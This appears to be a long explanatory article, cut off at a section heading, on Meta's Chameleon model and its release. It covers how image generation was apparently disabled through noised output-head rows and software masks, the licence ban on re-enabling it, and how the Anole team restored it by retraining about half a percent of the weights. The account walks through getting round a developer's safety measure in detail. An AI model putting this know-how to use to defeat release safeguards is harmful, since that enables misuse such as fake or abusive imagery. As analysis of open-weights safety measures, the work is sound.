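# Meta's Chameleon: releasing an open model with image generation disabled, and how it was restored

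## How Chameleon reads and produces images

Chameleon is a family of AI models that FAIR, Meta's fundamental research laboratory, trained to take in and produce text and images in any order. On 18 June 2024, Meta (2024) released two of them, with 7 and 34 billion parameters, in a version that accepts images but answers only in text. The company noted that "risks remain" and withheld image generation. Within three weeks, a group outside Meta had restored image output in the smaller model and published the result as Anole. Chern, Su and colleagues (2024) report in *ANOLE* that the training used 5,859 images and took about half an hour on eight graphics processors. It changed fewer than 40 million parameters, under one percent of the total.

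Parameters, also called weights, are the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. During training, a program compares the network's prediction with the right answer, moves each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this over a huge number of examples. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a small set of examples. The person doing it can adjust every parameter or freeze most of them and adjust only a few.

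All of this requires a copy of the parameters. A company that offers a model only through a website doesn't share them, but anyone who downloads an open-weights model can run and alter its parameters, whatever the licence says. Chameleon's weights are on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, where visitors must accept a research licence before downloading them. On the download page, Meta (2024) labels the larger model as having 30 billion parameters, and some papers use the same label.

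### From picture to tokens

Language models work on tokens, the numbered items of a fixed vocabulary. In an ordinary model each token stands for a word or part of a word, but Chameleon's vocabulary also has tokens for pieces of a picture. *MoMa* (Lin, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024), which presents a later Meta project built on the same design, describes a vocabulary of 65,536 entries, 8,192 of them for images, with each 512 by 512 pixel picture converted into 1,024 tokens.

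A separate network, the image tokenizer, handles the conversion in both directions. It is a modified VQGAN, a type of network that learns to squeeze images into codes and rebuild them, and Meta trained it from scratch on an unpublished set of licensed images, as *Analyzing The Language of Visual Tokens* (2024) reports. The first half, the encoder, reduces the picture to a grid of 32 by 32 vectors, each a list of 256 numbers that describes roughly one patch of 16 by 16 pixels. The tokenizer also holds a codebook of 8,192 reference vectors of the same length. For every vector *z* from the encoder, the software looks for the nearest reference vector and keeps only its number *k*:

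$$k = \arg\min_{j} \lVert z - e_j \rVert$$

Here *e*ⱼ is the *j*-th reference vector. Reading the grid row by row gives a sequence of 1,024 whole numbers, each of which has its own entry in Chameleon's vocabulary alongside the words. The second half, the decoder, takes 1,024 such numbers, looks up their reference vectors and turns those into pixels.

Rounding every patch to one of 8,192 possibilities discards a lot of information. Each choice carries 13 bits, so a whole picture comes to about 1.7 kilobytes, against 786 kilobytes for the raw pixels. *Transfusion* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024) identifies this loss as the drawback of the approach. In a controlled comparison, its method, which keeps images as continuous vectors, produced better pictures than Chameleon's with less than a third of the computation. *Lumina-mGPT* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) adds that the tokenizer limits the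 quality of any image the model can produce. The advantage of the design is that it is simple, because after this step a picture is just another sequence of tokens.

### From tokens to the next token

Chameleon's main network is a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, and it largely follows Meta's text model Llama 2, according to Lee, Golden and colleagues (2025) in *Characterizing and Efficiently Accelerating Multimodal Generation Model Inference*. Hugging Face's *Chameleon* documentation page lists the settings of the 7B model. For each incoming token, the model first looks up a vector of 4,096 numbers in an input table. The vectors then pass through 32 layers in sequence, and in every layer each position draws in information from the positions before it, words and image patches alike. These layers make up the transformer body, which holds most of what the model has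 learned. At the last position in the sequence, the body outputs a vector *h* that summarizes everything so far in a form useful for predicting what comes next.

The output head (LM_head in the code) makes the prediction. It is a table with one row of 4,096 weights for every entry in the vocabulary. Multiplying a row with *h*, number by number, and adding up the results gives a logit, the raw score for that row's token coming next. The softmax function turns the logits *x* of all 65,536 tokens into probabilities *p*:

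$$p_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{x_j}}$$

The software then draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and starts over.

If three tokens have logits of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives them probabilities of about 67, 24 and 9 percent. Setting the first logit to an extremely low value drops that token's probability to zero and raises the other two to 73 and 27 percent. Programmers call this masking and use it to rule out tokens without changing the weights. Damage to one row of the head stays fairly contained because it makes one token's logit wrong, and so its probability too high or too low, but leaves the other logits unchanged.

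The output head has 8,192 rows for image tokens, each with 4,096 weights. That is about 34 million weights, or half a percent of the 7B model, which is consistent with the figure of fewer than 40 million that Chern and colleagues give for the part they retrained. The settings on Hugging Face show that, unlike in some other models, the input table and the output head do not share weights. Chameleon therefore uses different weights to read an image token than to score it for output.

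### One prompt from request to pixels

Suppose image output works and a user asks for a red bicycle leaning against a brick wall. The text tokenizer turns the request into about a dozen tokens, the body processes them, and the head scores all 65,536 candidates for the next token. The model may write a few words first, but eventually it samples a special token that marks the beginning of an image.

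Inference code that bears Meta's copyright notice and runs a public demonstration of Anole shows the next steps. The begin-image token switches the program into an image mode, in which it can choose only from the 8,192 image tokens. The first token it picks determines the top left patch, maybe a bit of brick. That token joins the sequence, and the body computes the scores for the second patch from the request and the first patch. By the time the program reaches the wheels, hundreds of earlier patches influence each choice. After 1,024 image tokens, the program itself adds an end-image token and returns to text mode, where the model can comment on the bicycle or stop. The decoder turns the 1,024 tokens into pixels. Chameleon can handle 4,096 tokens at a time, so one picture fills a quarter of the space. The program blocks the begin-image token when too little room remains for a complete picture.

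Chameleon uses the same sequence format to read a photograph. The encoder converts the photograph into 1,024 tokens. The software then puts the begin-image and end-image tokens around them, a step also described in the documentation of vLLM, an open-source program for running models. The body processes all of these tokens together with the user's question, and the head picks text tokens for the answer.

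Lee and colleagues timed image captioning and image generation on a single Nvidia A100 processor before applying any speed-ups. Captioning a picture in 30 tokens of text took about 3 seconds. Generating a picture from a prompt of about 14 tokens took 1,024 steps and roughly 160 seconds. Generation took longer partly because the model runs twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without, to favour the tokens that the prompt makes more likely.

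Researchers often use GenEval to test how well generated images match prompts about objects, counts, colours and positions. For example, it can check whether an image contains only one bicycle and whether that bicycle is red. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

### How Meta trained it

Meta had built a model of this kind before. *Scaling Autoregressive Multi-Modal Models* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, July 2023) presented CM3Leon (pronounced "chameleon"), a single transformer that generated both text and images from tokens. Georgia Tech's lecture slides *L15 Chameleon* list it as a precursor of the 2024 model.

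Meta trained Chameleon's transformer from scratch on text, code and images together, to predict the next token whether it belonged to a word or a picture. The penalty at each position is −log *p*, where *p* is the softmax probability of the token that came next, so the penalty is large when the model confidently predicts the wrong token. A patch of sky in the wrong place is penalized in the same way as a wrong word. Meta also added a small term called z-loss to keep the training stable, as Liu and colleagues note. When they left it out of their own training runs on Chameleon, the logits surged and training did not converge.

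Published figures for the amount of training data differ. VentureBeat's *Meta introduces Chameleon, a state-of-the-art multimodal model* gives 4.4 trillion tokens, while The Decoder and the Meta researchers Lin and colleagues give about 10 trillion. The smaller figure seems to be the size of the dataset, and the larger one the number of tokens processed in training, including repeats. Metaverse Imagen's *Chameleon*, a set of third-party notes and a weak source, gives 2.1 passes over the data and 9.2 trillion tokens in total, which matches a dataset of 4.4 trillion tokens.

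VentureBeat reports that training the two sizes of Chameleon took more than 5 million GPU-hours in total. A GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour. Anole took four GPU-hours, using eight processors for half an hour.

### One network for two jobs

Many systems that both read and produce images combine separate models. Zhou and colleagues describe two arrangements, in which a language model either calls a diffusion model as a tool or has one grafted onto it. A diffusion model makes an image by starting with random noise and removing it in steps. Emu2 and DreamLLM both depend on one, according to Chern and colleagues. A developer who wants to withhold image output from such a system can leave the diffusion model out of the download. The remaining language model may still produce a description of the picture, or a vector meant for the missing model, but most of the knowledge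 of how to render the picture was in the part the developer kept.

Meta described Chameleon as having "a single unified architecture for both encoding and decoding". It does have one separable part, the image tokenizer's decoder, but that part only translates finished tokens into pixels. The transformer settles what the picture shows, where the bicycle stands and where the wall ends, one token at a time. The overlap between the two jobs is large:

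| Part | Reading an image | Producing an image |
|---|---|---|
| Image encoder | Used | Not used |
| Input table | Used | Used |
| Transformer body | Used | Used |
| Output head, text rows | Used for the answer | Used only for text around the image |
| Output head, image rows | Not used | Used |
| Image decoder | Not used | Used |

A model that reads images and writes text doesn't need the image decoder or the rows of the output head that score image tokens. The decoder is easy to leave out, but anyone who has the encoder can turn any number of images into tokens and train a new decoder on the pairs. The image rows are also easy to delete or corrupt, and doing so doesn't affect image reading or text generation because the input table is separate. But the rest of the model is unchanged and still produces, at every step, the vector from which those rows picked the next image token, so someone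 who wants to restore image generation only has to relearn half a percent of the model.

The thorough option is to remove image generation from the body itself, but the shared design makes this difficult. To predict the next patch of a half-finished bicycle, the body must recognize that the patches so far show a bicycle from the side, with one wheel still missing. It must recognize much of the same to answer a question about a photograph of a bicycle. The weights aren't labeled by use, and training that damages image generation is likely to damage image understanding too.

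The overlap depends on the training as well as the design. If Meta had built the same network but penalised only its errors on text tokens, the model could have learned to read images without learning to produce them. Chameleon did learn to produce them, so a release that left the body of the network unchanged could only suppress that ability.

The released model describes photographs well. In ICLR Blogposts' *Fine-Tuning Token-Based Large Multimodal Models*, members of the Anole team reason from this that the encoder and the transformer layers must be working properly, and that the fault is therefore probably in the head. The inference is sound for reading images but weaker for producing them, because Meta could in principle have retrained the transformer layers in a way that damaged image generation without affecting recognition. The model would write good captions in either case, so telling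 the two apart requires inspecting the weights or trying to generate images with them.

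## What Meta announced and what its licence forbade

Meta announced Chameleon's release in two posts on 18 June 2024, one on its AI research blog and one in its corporate newsroom. It mentioned only in the research blog post that the models would not produce images.

The blog post covers Chameleon in two paragraphs. In the first, Meta describes the full model family as it existed inside the company and invites readers to imagine combining prompts and pictures "to create an entirely new scene". In the second, Meta says it is releasing "key components" of the 7B and 34B models under a research-only licence. It says it has "safety tuned" them, which usually means extra training to make a model refuse harmful requests, and limited them to "text-only output". Meta says it has taken steps to develop the models responsibly, but adds, "we recognize that risks remain". It then writes, "At this time,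 we are not releasing the Chameleon image generation model."

Meta probably meant that it withheld image generation because of the remaining risks, but it never says so explicitly. It describes them as risks of "these models", the ones it was releasing, and doesn't name any specific risk. It also doesn't explain how it stopped the models from producing images, or whether the safety tuning had anything to do with it.

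The phrase "image generation model" is odd because Chameleon handles text and images in one network, so Meta had no separate image model to hold back. Meta may have meant the image decoder, or a version of the whole network with image output enabled. "At this time" left room for a later release, and the Hugging Face documentation describes the image generation module as "not released yet".

Meta ended the passage by saying it hoped outside researchers would use the released models to design "new detection and mitigation strategies". They could do this for text, for instance by studying how a harmful picture in the prompt changes the model's answer. But they couldn't use the models to test a detector for Chameleon's images, because Meta had released them with image generation disabled.

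Meta's newsroom post, *Releasing New AI Research Models to Accelerate Innovation at Scale*, has a section headed "Meta Chameleon Can Process and Generate Both Text and Images". It repeats the line about creating a new scene but omits the safety tuning, the text-only output, the remaining risks and the withheld image model. The only hints of a limit are the phrases "key components" and "research-only license", so someone who read only this post would expect the download to generate images. The omissions may be due to trimming, since newsroom posts are short and meant for a general audience, but prospective users most needed to know that the released model produced only text.

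Some of the confusion spread to press coverage and users. VentureBeat reported the restriction accurately. Tom's Guide's *Meta just dropped an open source GPT-4o style model* also said that the public version could only write text, but a few paragraphs earlier it had suggested asking Chameleon for a summer solstice itinerary with matching pictures. On Hugging Face, a user named xqwu asked the Chameleon team for example code to generate an image, in a post titled *Code for image generation*. Meta's download page there labelled the model as one that turns images and text into text, but gave no explanation, only a promise of "more details and usage examples coming soon".

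### What users could and could not do

Meta gave out the weights only on request. People who applied through GitHub received a download link by email. On Hugging Face, Meta (2024) asked for a name, date of birth, country and affiliation, collected the location of the visitor's IP address, and provided a button to accept the licence and acceptable use policy.

Meta's *Chameleon Research License* (2024) gives researchers fairly broad rights. Section 2 lets them use, copy, distribute and modify the model and create derivative works from it, for noncommercial research only. If they pass on the model or a derivative, they must do so under the same terms and include a copy of them. Under section 7, they own their modifications. The definition of the licensed material also covers code for training and fine-tuning, although Meta's GitHub page offers only a viewer, a set of evaluation prompts and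 software for running the model.

Section 3 of the licence lists what users may not do, or help anyone else to do. Along with commercial use and violations of export controls, Meta prohibits using "any equipment, device, software, or other means" to remove its protections, to get around usage restrictions or other safety measures, "or to enable functionality disabled by Meta". The acceptable use policy, which forms part of the licence, repeats this ban directly after the one on malware, under the heading of violating the law or other people's rights.

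Neither document mentions image generation, so a user has to read the research blog to find out what Meta disabled. In the blog, Meta says it is "not releasing" a model, while the licence refers to disabled functionality. The difference could matter in a dispute. If Meta had left a part out of the download, a researcher who trained a replacement could argue that this was a new function, but if the ability was still in the weights and Meta had only suppressed it, the researcher would be switching it back on. Chameleon's shared design fits the second description better, and "other means" is broad enough to include fine-tuning.

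As written, the permission to modify the model is compatible with the ban on re-enabling image generation. Meta grants the rights in section 2 "subject to" compliance with the rest of the agreement, so users may change the model in any way that section 3 doesn't rule out. This rule is hard to apply to a neural network, which has no marked boundary between the part users may change and the part they must leave alone.

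Suppose a researcher fine-tunes all of Chameleon's parameters on the text and images of medical articles to improve its descriptions of X-rays. If the training also penalises errors on image tokens, the model could regain some ability to produce images as a side effect. The licence forbids using means "to enable" a disabled function, which suggests that purpose matters, and the researcher had a different purpose. But that defence becomes weaker once the researcher notices the restored ability and keeps using it.

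The licence creates a more serious problem for safety research. The obvious way to test Meta's block is to try to undo it, and the licence makes no exception for such tests. Meta invited outsiders to work on mitigation strategies while prohibiting the experiment that would show whether its own mitigation worked. A researcher could ask for permission first, but the licence doesn't set out a procedure for this.

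Someone who restores image output breaks the licence's ban on enabling disabled functions but, as between them and Meta, owns the modification. If they publish the modified model, they must attach the same licence, so the ban also applies to the recipients. But image output already works in the model the recipients get, so they can generate pictures without enabling anything and arguably comply with the ban.

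### Where the ban came from

Meta reused the ban from an earlier licence, the *Seamless Licensing Agreement* (2023), which covers a family of speech translation models. That agreement has the same structure and almost the same clause, including the words about functionality disabled by Meta. The Chameleon version adds "or other safety measures" and loosens the definition of noncommercial research, from work with no direct or indirect commercial gain to work "not primarily intended" for it. The revised text also contains drafting errors. The definition of "Chameleon" has a placeholder for the link to the files, though a court could probably still work out which model the parties meant, and section 11 begins with a leftover half-sentence.

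The acceptable use policy is stronger evidence that Meta had begun to think about re-enabling. The ban isn't in Meta's *Seamless Acceptable Use Policy* or in its *Acceptable Use Policy* for Llama 3, the text model released two months before Chameleon. After Chameleon, the ban appears in the main Llama series, first in the *Use Policy* for Llama 3.2 and then in the one for Llama 4. Both prohibit actions "to intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures, or to enable" disabled functions. The new word "intentionally" would help the X-ray researcher if it applied to the whole sentence, but grammatically it applies only to the first half.

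Llama 3.2 and 4 reached far more users than Chameleon, so a clause that began in research licences became a normal part of Meta's terms, though not all of them include it today. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that Meta released this 30-billion-parameter multimodal model in August 2026 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) points out that open-source software, by definition, can't have use restrictions.

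### What Meta could do about a breach

The only response to a breach set out in the licence is termination under section 8. Meta may end the agreement if a user breaks any of its terms, and the user must then delete the model and stop using it. Termination is automatic only for users who sue over intellectual property in Chameleon; otherwise Meta has to decide to act. The prohibitions in section 3 still apply after termination. Meta didn't include a fixed penalty, a right to inspect users' computers or a way to recall copies they had passed on. It could still sue under general law for damages or a court order in California, whose law and courts govern the agreement.

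Users also agree to cover Meta against third-party claims arising from their use or distribution of the model. If someone restored image output and a person shown in a fake picture sued Meta, Meta could try to recover its costs from whoever restored it. This might deter a university more than having to delete some files.

The duty to delete covers only the "Chameleon Materials", meaning Meta's models and documentation and any portion of them. A restored model consists almost entirely of Meta's original parameters, so the user would have to delete it. But a small file with only the retrained parameters belongs to the user and arguably falls outside the definition. Anyone who still had the original model could combine it with that file.

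Meta would have to learn of a breach before it could act on it. The policy includes an email address for reporting violations and unlicensed uses. Meta knew from the access form who had downloaded the model from its pages, but not who had received a copy from those people.

It is uncertain whether a court would enforce such terms. A licence of this kind normally relies on copyright, which lets the owner attach conditions to permitting what would otherwise be infringement. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* notes that it's unclear whether copyright protects machine learning models, and cites an argument that developers can't sue downstream licensees for violating use restrictions. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) argues that developers probably don't hold copyright in their weights, and that many "responsible AI" restrictions on open models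 are therefore probably unenforceable. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports no settled precedent, but considers copyright in weights unlikely because the law requires a human author.

Without copyright, Meta would have to rely on contract law, where its position is better than that of many developers. Chameleon's users gave their names and pressed a button marked "I Accept", which is much better evidence of an agreement than a licence file that nobody has to open. The evidence is weaker for people who got the weights elsewhere. Under the licence, accessing the model counts as acceptance, but *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* warns that developers will often have no valid contract with the people they want to sue. It also argues that copyright law increasingly overrides contract terms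 that restrict copying. Meta could reply that enabling a function isn't copying. An opponent could answer that the clause prohibits a certain kind of derivative work, and that copyright law governs derivative works.

*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* concludes that developers should put more emphasis on technical measures and that legislators should deal with misuse by statute. Meta did use a technical measure with Chameleon, and the licence's ban was a backup. The ban could deter a company or university with a reputation to protect. It would do little against an anonymous user who wanted to make illegal images, since that person already ignores the law, which is a more serious prohibition than a licence.

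### Why Meta may have withheld images

Meta's announcements give no reason for withholding image output beyond the remark that risks remain. In May 2024, when Meta had published the paper but not the models, Armen Aghajanyan, one of the project's researchers, wrote in a post that Tom's Guide quotes that the models "were done training 5 months ago" and that the team had "progressed significantly since then". According to The Decoder's *Meta's Chameleon AI model blends text and images*, Aghajanyan saw Chameleon as only the beginning of Meta's work to share what it knew about this type of model. These remarks don't mention the restriction, but they make it less likely that Meta withheld image output merely for lack of time, since by June it had had the finished models for about half a year.

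Soon afterwards, a post on Hugging Face announced that the site's software now supported Chameleon and said that image generation was disabled "to prevent malicious use". This reason is plausible, but the phrase doesn't come from Meta's announcement.

The acceptable use policy is the nearest thing to a list of Meta's concerns. It prohibits child sexual abuse material, pornography, impersonation, disinformation and infringement of others' rights, any of which could be a reason to withhold image generation. But the Seamless policy contains the same bans, for models that handle only speech and text. That older policy is more explicit about pictures in one respect, since it prohibits imitating a person's "voice or likeness" without consent, "including non-consensual sexual imagery", while Chameleon's has only a general ban on impersonation. If Meta had written the Chameleon policy with image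 generation in mind, it would probably have kept the stronger wording. The new policy does add identity to the personal information that users may not infer without the necessary rights and consents, which makes sense for a model that can process photographs of people.

The reasons given here are therefore inferences. The most likely concern seems to be sexual imagery of children and of real adults who haven't consented. A company that runs an image generator on its own servers can filter requests, check the pictures and close accounts. It can do none of this once users have downloaded open weights, and those users can train away the model's safety refusals. This would explain why Meta showed image generation in a paper but didn't release it.

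Meta may also have worried about political fakes and embarrassment. It released Chameleon less than five months before a US presidential election, and in February Google had paused Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people after it produced historically inaccurate ones. The Guardian's *Grok doesn’t reject prompts depicting violent and explicit content* describes the kind of episode Meta may have wanted to avoid. When Elon Musk's chatbot Grok got an image generator with few safeguards that August, users flooded the social network X with offensive pictures of politicians and celebrities. This happened two months after Chameleon's release, so it can't have influenced the decision, but Meta could have foreseen the problem without it.

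The case that copyright concerns led Meta to disable image output is weaker. Meta knew about the issue. The Decoder's *Meta's new state-of-the-art versatile image model is trained solely on licensed data* reports that Meta's researchers used licensed images for CM3Leon, Chameleon's predecessor, and wrote that this let them "avoid concerns related to images ownership and attribution". Disabling image output makes users less likely to get a recognisable copy of somebody's photograph, but it doesn't address a complaint that Meta used the photograph in training.

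Biased depictions could be another concern. In the same blog post, Meta described its work on measuring how badly text-to-image systems represent different parts of the world, including a study with more than 65,000 annotations, but it didn't connect this work to Chameleon.

The terms of the other FAIR models and tools released or promised that day help to narrow things down:

| Release | Purpose | Terms |
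|---|---|---|
| AudioSeal | Marking and detecting AI-generated speech | Commercial licence, with training code |
| JASCO | Generating music from text, chords or beats | Promised for later that month: code under the permissive MIT licence, weights for noncommercial use |
| Multi-token prediction | Completing computer code | Noncommercial research only |
| Chameleon | Answering in text about text and images | Noncommercial research only, image output withheld |

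Meta put the fewest restrictions on the tool for catching fakes, which is consistent with ranking the releases by risk. The other licences fit that ranking less well. A model that completes computer code got much the same licence as Chameleon, although it can't produce a fake photograph, so the research-only terms may have had as much to do with protecting Meta's commercial interests as with safety. Withholding image output is better evidence that Meta was concerned about misuse. The noncommercial licence already barred competitors from putting Chameleon in their products, and Meta was willing to let outsiders generate music with JASCO, so it didn't object to releasing generative media as such. Pictures differ from music mainly because they can show real people, children and events that never happened.

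## What inspection of the released weights and code showed

Meta didn't say how it had stopped Chameleon from producing images, so outsiders worked it out from the released files. In the output head, the rows that score image tokens contain abnormal values, as if someone had added noise to them. Hugging Face's software for running the model also blocked those tokens. Meta's release seems to have contained everything else needed to produce images, including the decoder that turns tokens into pixels.

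### The damaged rows

The released model described photographs well, so the Anole team suspected a problem in its output head. They plotted the head's weights as a heatmap, in which colour shows the value of each weight. In their ICLR Blogposts article, they describe the values for the image tokens, numbers 4 to 8197, as "noticeably abnormal, as if noise has been added". A second heatmap shows Anole's head, where retraining had removed the anomaly.

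Noise of this kind would spoil the scores in a simple way. If *w*ᵢ is the original row for image token *i*, *n*ᵢ the noise and *h* the vector from the transformer body, the logit becomes

$$(w_i + n_i)\cdot h = w_i\cdot h + n_i\cdot h$$

The first term is the score the token would have had before the damage, and the second is an error. If the 4,096 numbers in *n*ᵢ are random with a standard deviation of σ, the error is typically about σ times the length of *h*. When the error exceeds the difference in score between a good and a bad candidate for the next patch, the ranking of the image tokens is close to random. The vector *h* may still represent part of a bicycle wheel, but the head no longer gives the matching token the highest score.

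The heatmap alone is weak evidence. The article gives no averages or spreads for the damaged and undamaged rows, and the team couldn't compare the released head with Meta's original, which isn't public. They therefore couldn't tell whether Meta had replaced the learned values with random numbers or only added noise, which, if weak, would leave much of the original in place. Retraining these rows while the rest of the model stayed frozen was enough to bring images back, which is stronger evidence that the fault lay in them.

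The damage was more plausibly deliberate than an accident of Meta's safety tuning. If that tuning used only text answers, it would have changed the image tokens' rows very little. Each training step moves a wrong token's row in proportion to the probability the model gave that token, and in the middle of a text answer an image token's probability is already close to zero. An accident would also be unlikely to affect the image tokens and leave the text tokens alone.

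Meta doesn't appear to have confirmed that it altered the weights. Neither its GitHub page nor the Chameleon licence describes any change to them, and xqwu's request on Hugging Face for image generation code shows no reply. Even the Anole team didn't mention noise at first. In their July 2024 paper, Chern and colleagues wrote only that the open version does not support image generation, and that its training on text and images should "theoretically" have given it the ability.

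It is also unclear why Meta would choose noise. Many networks add a constant, called a bias, to each output's score. With biases, Meta could have built a mask into the weights by giving every image token a very large negative bias, although users could have reset those numbers without any training. Hugging Face's code shows that Chameleon's head has no biases, so Meta had to change the rows themselves. Deleting them would have shrunk the vocabulary and broken software that expects 65,536 entries. Setting them to zero would have kept the table's shape and erased the learned values.

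### How many parameters Meta damaged

The range from 4 to 8197 contains 8,194 entries, two more than the number of reference vectors in the codebook. The extra two mark the start and end of a picture. In Hugging Face's listed settings, the end-image token is 8196 and the begin-image token is 8197. That leaves 4 to 8195 for the patches, which is 8,192 numbers.

The patch rows hold about 34 million weights, half a percent of the 7B model. Stored at two bytes each, they take up about 67 megabytes, compared with roughly 14 gigabytes for the whole model.

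The Anole team says it retrained fewer than 40 million parameters, so it can't have retrained the whole head, which has about 268 million weights. The figure is too imprecise to show whether the team also retrained the two marker rows, which would add only 8,192 weights. It is also unclear whether Meta damaged those two rows. The article counts them as image tokens, but two rows among 65,536 would be nearly invisible on a heatmap.

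If the begin-image row is intact, the released model can still start a picture when a user asks for one, and the problem doesn't appear until the first patch. If that row is damaged too, the model may never start a picture or may try to start one in the middle of an unrelated answer.

### The mask in the software

Hugging Face added Chameleon to Transformers, its library for running and training models, on 17 July 2024, more than a week after Anole became public. The library's code also blocked image output. After the head computed its logits, the code set those of all 8,192 patch tokens to the lowest value the number format can hold.

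The evidence for this is pull request 32013, a proposed change to the library's code that would have let it produce images with Chameleon. A pull request lists the lines it would delete and add, and the mask is among the lines this one would delete. The mask consisted of two lines of code and a comment, and it did not change the weights.

The open-source program llama.cpp, which runs language models on ordinary computers, also masked image tokens. The record of the change that added Chameleon, *llama : add support for Chameleon (#8543)*, includes the step "suppress image token output".

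The developers may have had a practical reason for masking, apart from any concern about misuse. Damaged rows can interfere with text because softmax includes all 65,536 tokens at every step. With 8,192 random errors, the largest will typically be almost four times the standard deviation, so without a mask, a meaningless image token could occasionally score higher than every word in the middle of a sentence. Elsewhere, the pull request deletes the comment "we dont do image generation yet", which also suggests an unfinished feature more than a safety measure, although a Hugging Face post had said image generation was disabled because of malicious use.

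The mask also prevented fine-tuning from repairing the image rows. The code applied it before computing the training penalty, so whenever the correct answer was an image token, that token had a probability of zero. The penalty was then enormous, but it couldn't correct the rows because the code had overwritten their logits with a constant. A researcher who fine-tuned Chameleon on pictures with the unmodified library might therefore have mistaken this software block for the loss of the model's ability to generate images.

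Researchers who wanted image output used modified software. Align-Anything's *Chameleon Plus Fine-Tuning Pipeline*, a guide to training Chameleon to mix text and images, says the official library does not support image output from the model and tells readers to install a modified copy.

### What happens without the mask

Pull request 32013 replaces the permanent mask with four settings. The default, text only, blocks the patch tokens and both markers. Image only blocks ordinary text. A mixed setting allows text until a begin-image token appears, and then only patch tokens for 1,024 steps. The unrestricted setting has no mask.

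The software proposed in the pull request had a decoder and a way to turn the mask off, but the developer warned in the documentation that "the official model checkpoint currently only supports text generation" and directed users who want pictures to Anole. The remaining obstacle therefore had to be in the weights. This supports the Anole team's finding, though the developer may have relied on their work.

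If someone runs Meta's weights without the mask, the model will most likely output a begin-image token followed immediately by an end-image token. If the rows for these two tokens are intact, the begin-image token gets a high score when a user asks for a picture, and the software picks it. The body then produces a vector for the top left patch, but the patch rows no longer turn it into a high score for a suitable token. As a result, the end-image token can get the highest score, although during training it came only after 1,024 patches.

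This depends on how strong the noise is. If it raises the scores of some patch tokens above that of the end-image token, the model fills the image with unsuitable patches, which the decoder turns into a meaningless pattern. The pattern could be repetitive because the noise is part of the weights and doesn't change from step to step, so when consecutive vectors from the body are similar, the same few tokens keep getting the largest errors.

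The model could also produce an empty image under Hugging Face's original mask. The mask blocked every patch token but left the begin-image and end-image tokens available, as noted in a code comment. A model that started an image could only end it or return to text. This may be why the proposed text-only setting also blocks those two tokens.

### Whether Meta released the decoder

With the restored rows, the model produces a list of 1,024 image tokens, which a decoder must turn into an image. Hugging Face's library didn't have a decoder, but the script that converts Meta's files into Hugging Face's format suggests that Meta had released one.

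The script copies entries from the file in Meta's download that holds the image tokenizer's weights. The original version skips every entry with "decoder" in its name. The pull request deletes this exception and adds the code for a decoder network, so that the script copies those entries too. The exception suggests that Meta's file contained a decoder, since there would otherwise have been little reason to write it.

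This isn't proof that the file contained the decoder entries, because the script tolerates mismatches when it loads weights. If the entries had been missing, the script could have finished without an error and left the new network untrained. The evidence also can't show whether Meta had damaged the decoder in the same way as the output head.

Projects that produce images with Meta's file settle both points. Jang, Park and colleagues (2025), whose *LANTERN* presents a way to speed up image generation, tell users of Anole to download the original tokenizer weights "provided by Meta". They give the same instruction for Lumina-mGPT, a larger retraining of Chameleon, and explain that Hugging Face's version lacks the decoder. Liu and colleagues, who made Lumina-mGPT, send users to Meta's GitHub page for the same file. The file must therefore contain a decoder as well as an encoder.

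Anole's pictures also show that the decoder worked as Meta had released it, since a damaged decoder would have ruined them even with perfect tokens. The team retrained only the image rows of the output head, and the model produced recognisable coffee cups and polar bears.

Meta also seems to have released most of the software for using the decoder. Chern and colleagues say most of Anole's inference code is based on Chameleon's. The tokenizer code in Anole's demonstration also comes from Meta and is adapted from taming-transformers, the public code for VQGAN, with the training functions removed. Another copy, shared on Hugging Face as *image tokenizer*, has functions for turning a picture into tokens and the network's output back into a picture.

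Users also had the list that links each image token in Chameleon's vocabulary to a reference vector in the codebook. The vocabulary entries have names beginning with "IMGIMG", followed by letters that stand for the digits of the codebook number. Chameleon uses this list to turn codebook numbers into vocabulary entries when it reads an image, and uses it in reverse when it outputs one. Meta couldn't have removed the list without replacing it with something equivalent.

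Meta could have removed the decoder. Its layers, as specified in the pull request, total roughly 39 million parameters, slightly more than the damaged rows. The Anole team would then have had to train a new decoder as well, which would have taken longer than repairing the head. Meta may have left the decoder in because it considered the damage to the head sufficient, or because the encoder and decoder were in the same file.

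### The "image generation module"

Meta's Chameleon download included both the transformer that composes the picture and the decoder that renders it. The decoder was missing only from the version converted for Hugging Face's library. Hugging Face's documentation still stated in 2026 that Chameleon's "image generation module is not released yet", which wrongly suggests that Meta withheld a separate component.

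The documentation would be accurate if it stated that Meta had released the model with the image rows of its output head damaged. This also helps explain Meta's announcement that it was not releasing the "image generation model". Meta can't have meant the decoder, so it probably meant a version of the whole network with a working output head.

The licence's phrase about disabled functionality is mostly accurate, since most of the ability to generate images was still in the weights. But if Meta replaced the image rows with random numbers, a researcher who retrains them is adding a small part that Meta left out.

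The table shows the state of each component in Meta's download and in the version for Hugging Face's library in July 2024. "Intact" means only that the component works, because nobody outside Meta can compare it with the original.

| Component needed for image output | Meta's download | Hugging Face version |
|---|---|---|
| Input table | Intact | Intact |
| Transformer body | Intact | Intact |
| Output head, 8,192 patch rows | Damaged | Damaged and masked |
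| Output head, begin-image and end-image rows | Unclear | Unclear, not masked |
| List linking image tokens to the codebook | Intact | Intact |
| Codebook | Intact | Intact |
| Image decoder | Intact | Missing |
| Software for producing images | Mostly included, judging by Anole's code | Missing |

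## The fine-tuning experiments that brought image output back

The Generative AI Research Lab (GAIR), whose members work at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Fudan University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, published Anole on 8 July 2024, 20 days after Meta released Chameleon. GAIR retrained the image tokens' rows in the output head, which Meta had apparently filled with noise, and left the rest of the model unchanged. In later experiments it varied the number of images, the size of the model and the share of the parameters it trained. In the most informative experiment, it trained the head on four photographs of faces, and the model could then draw camels and wine glasses.

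### Retraining the image rows

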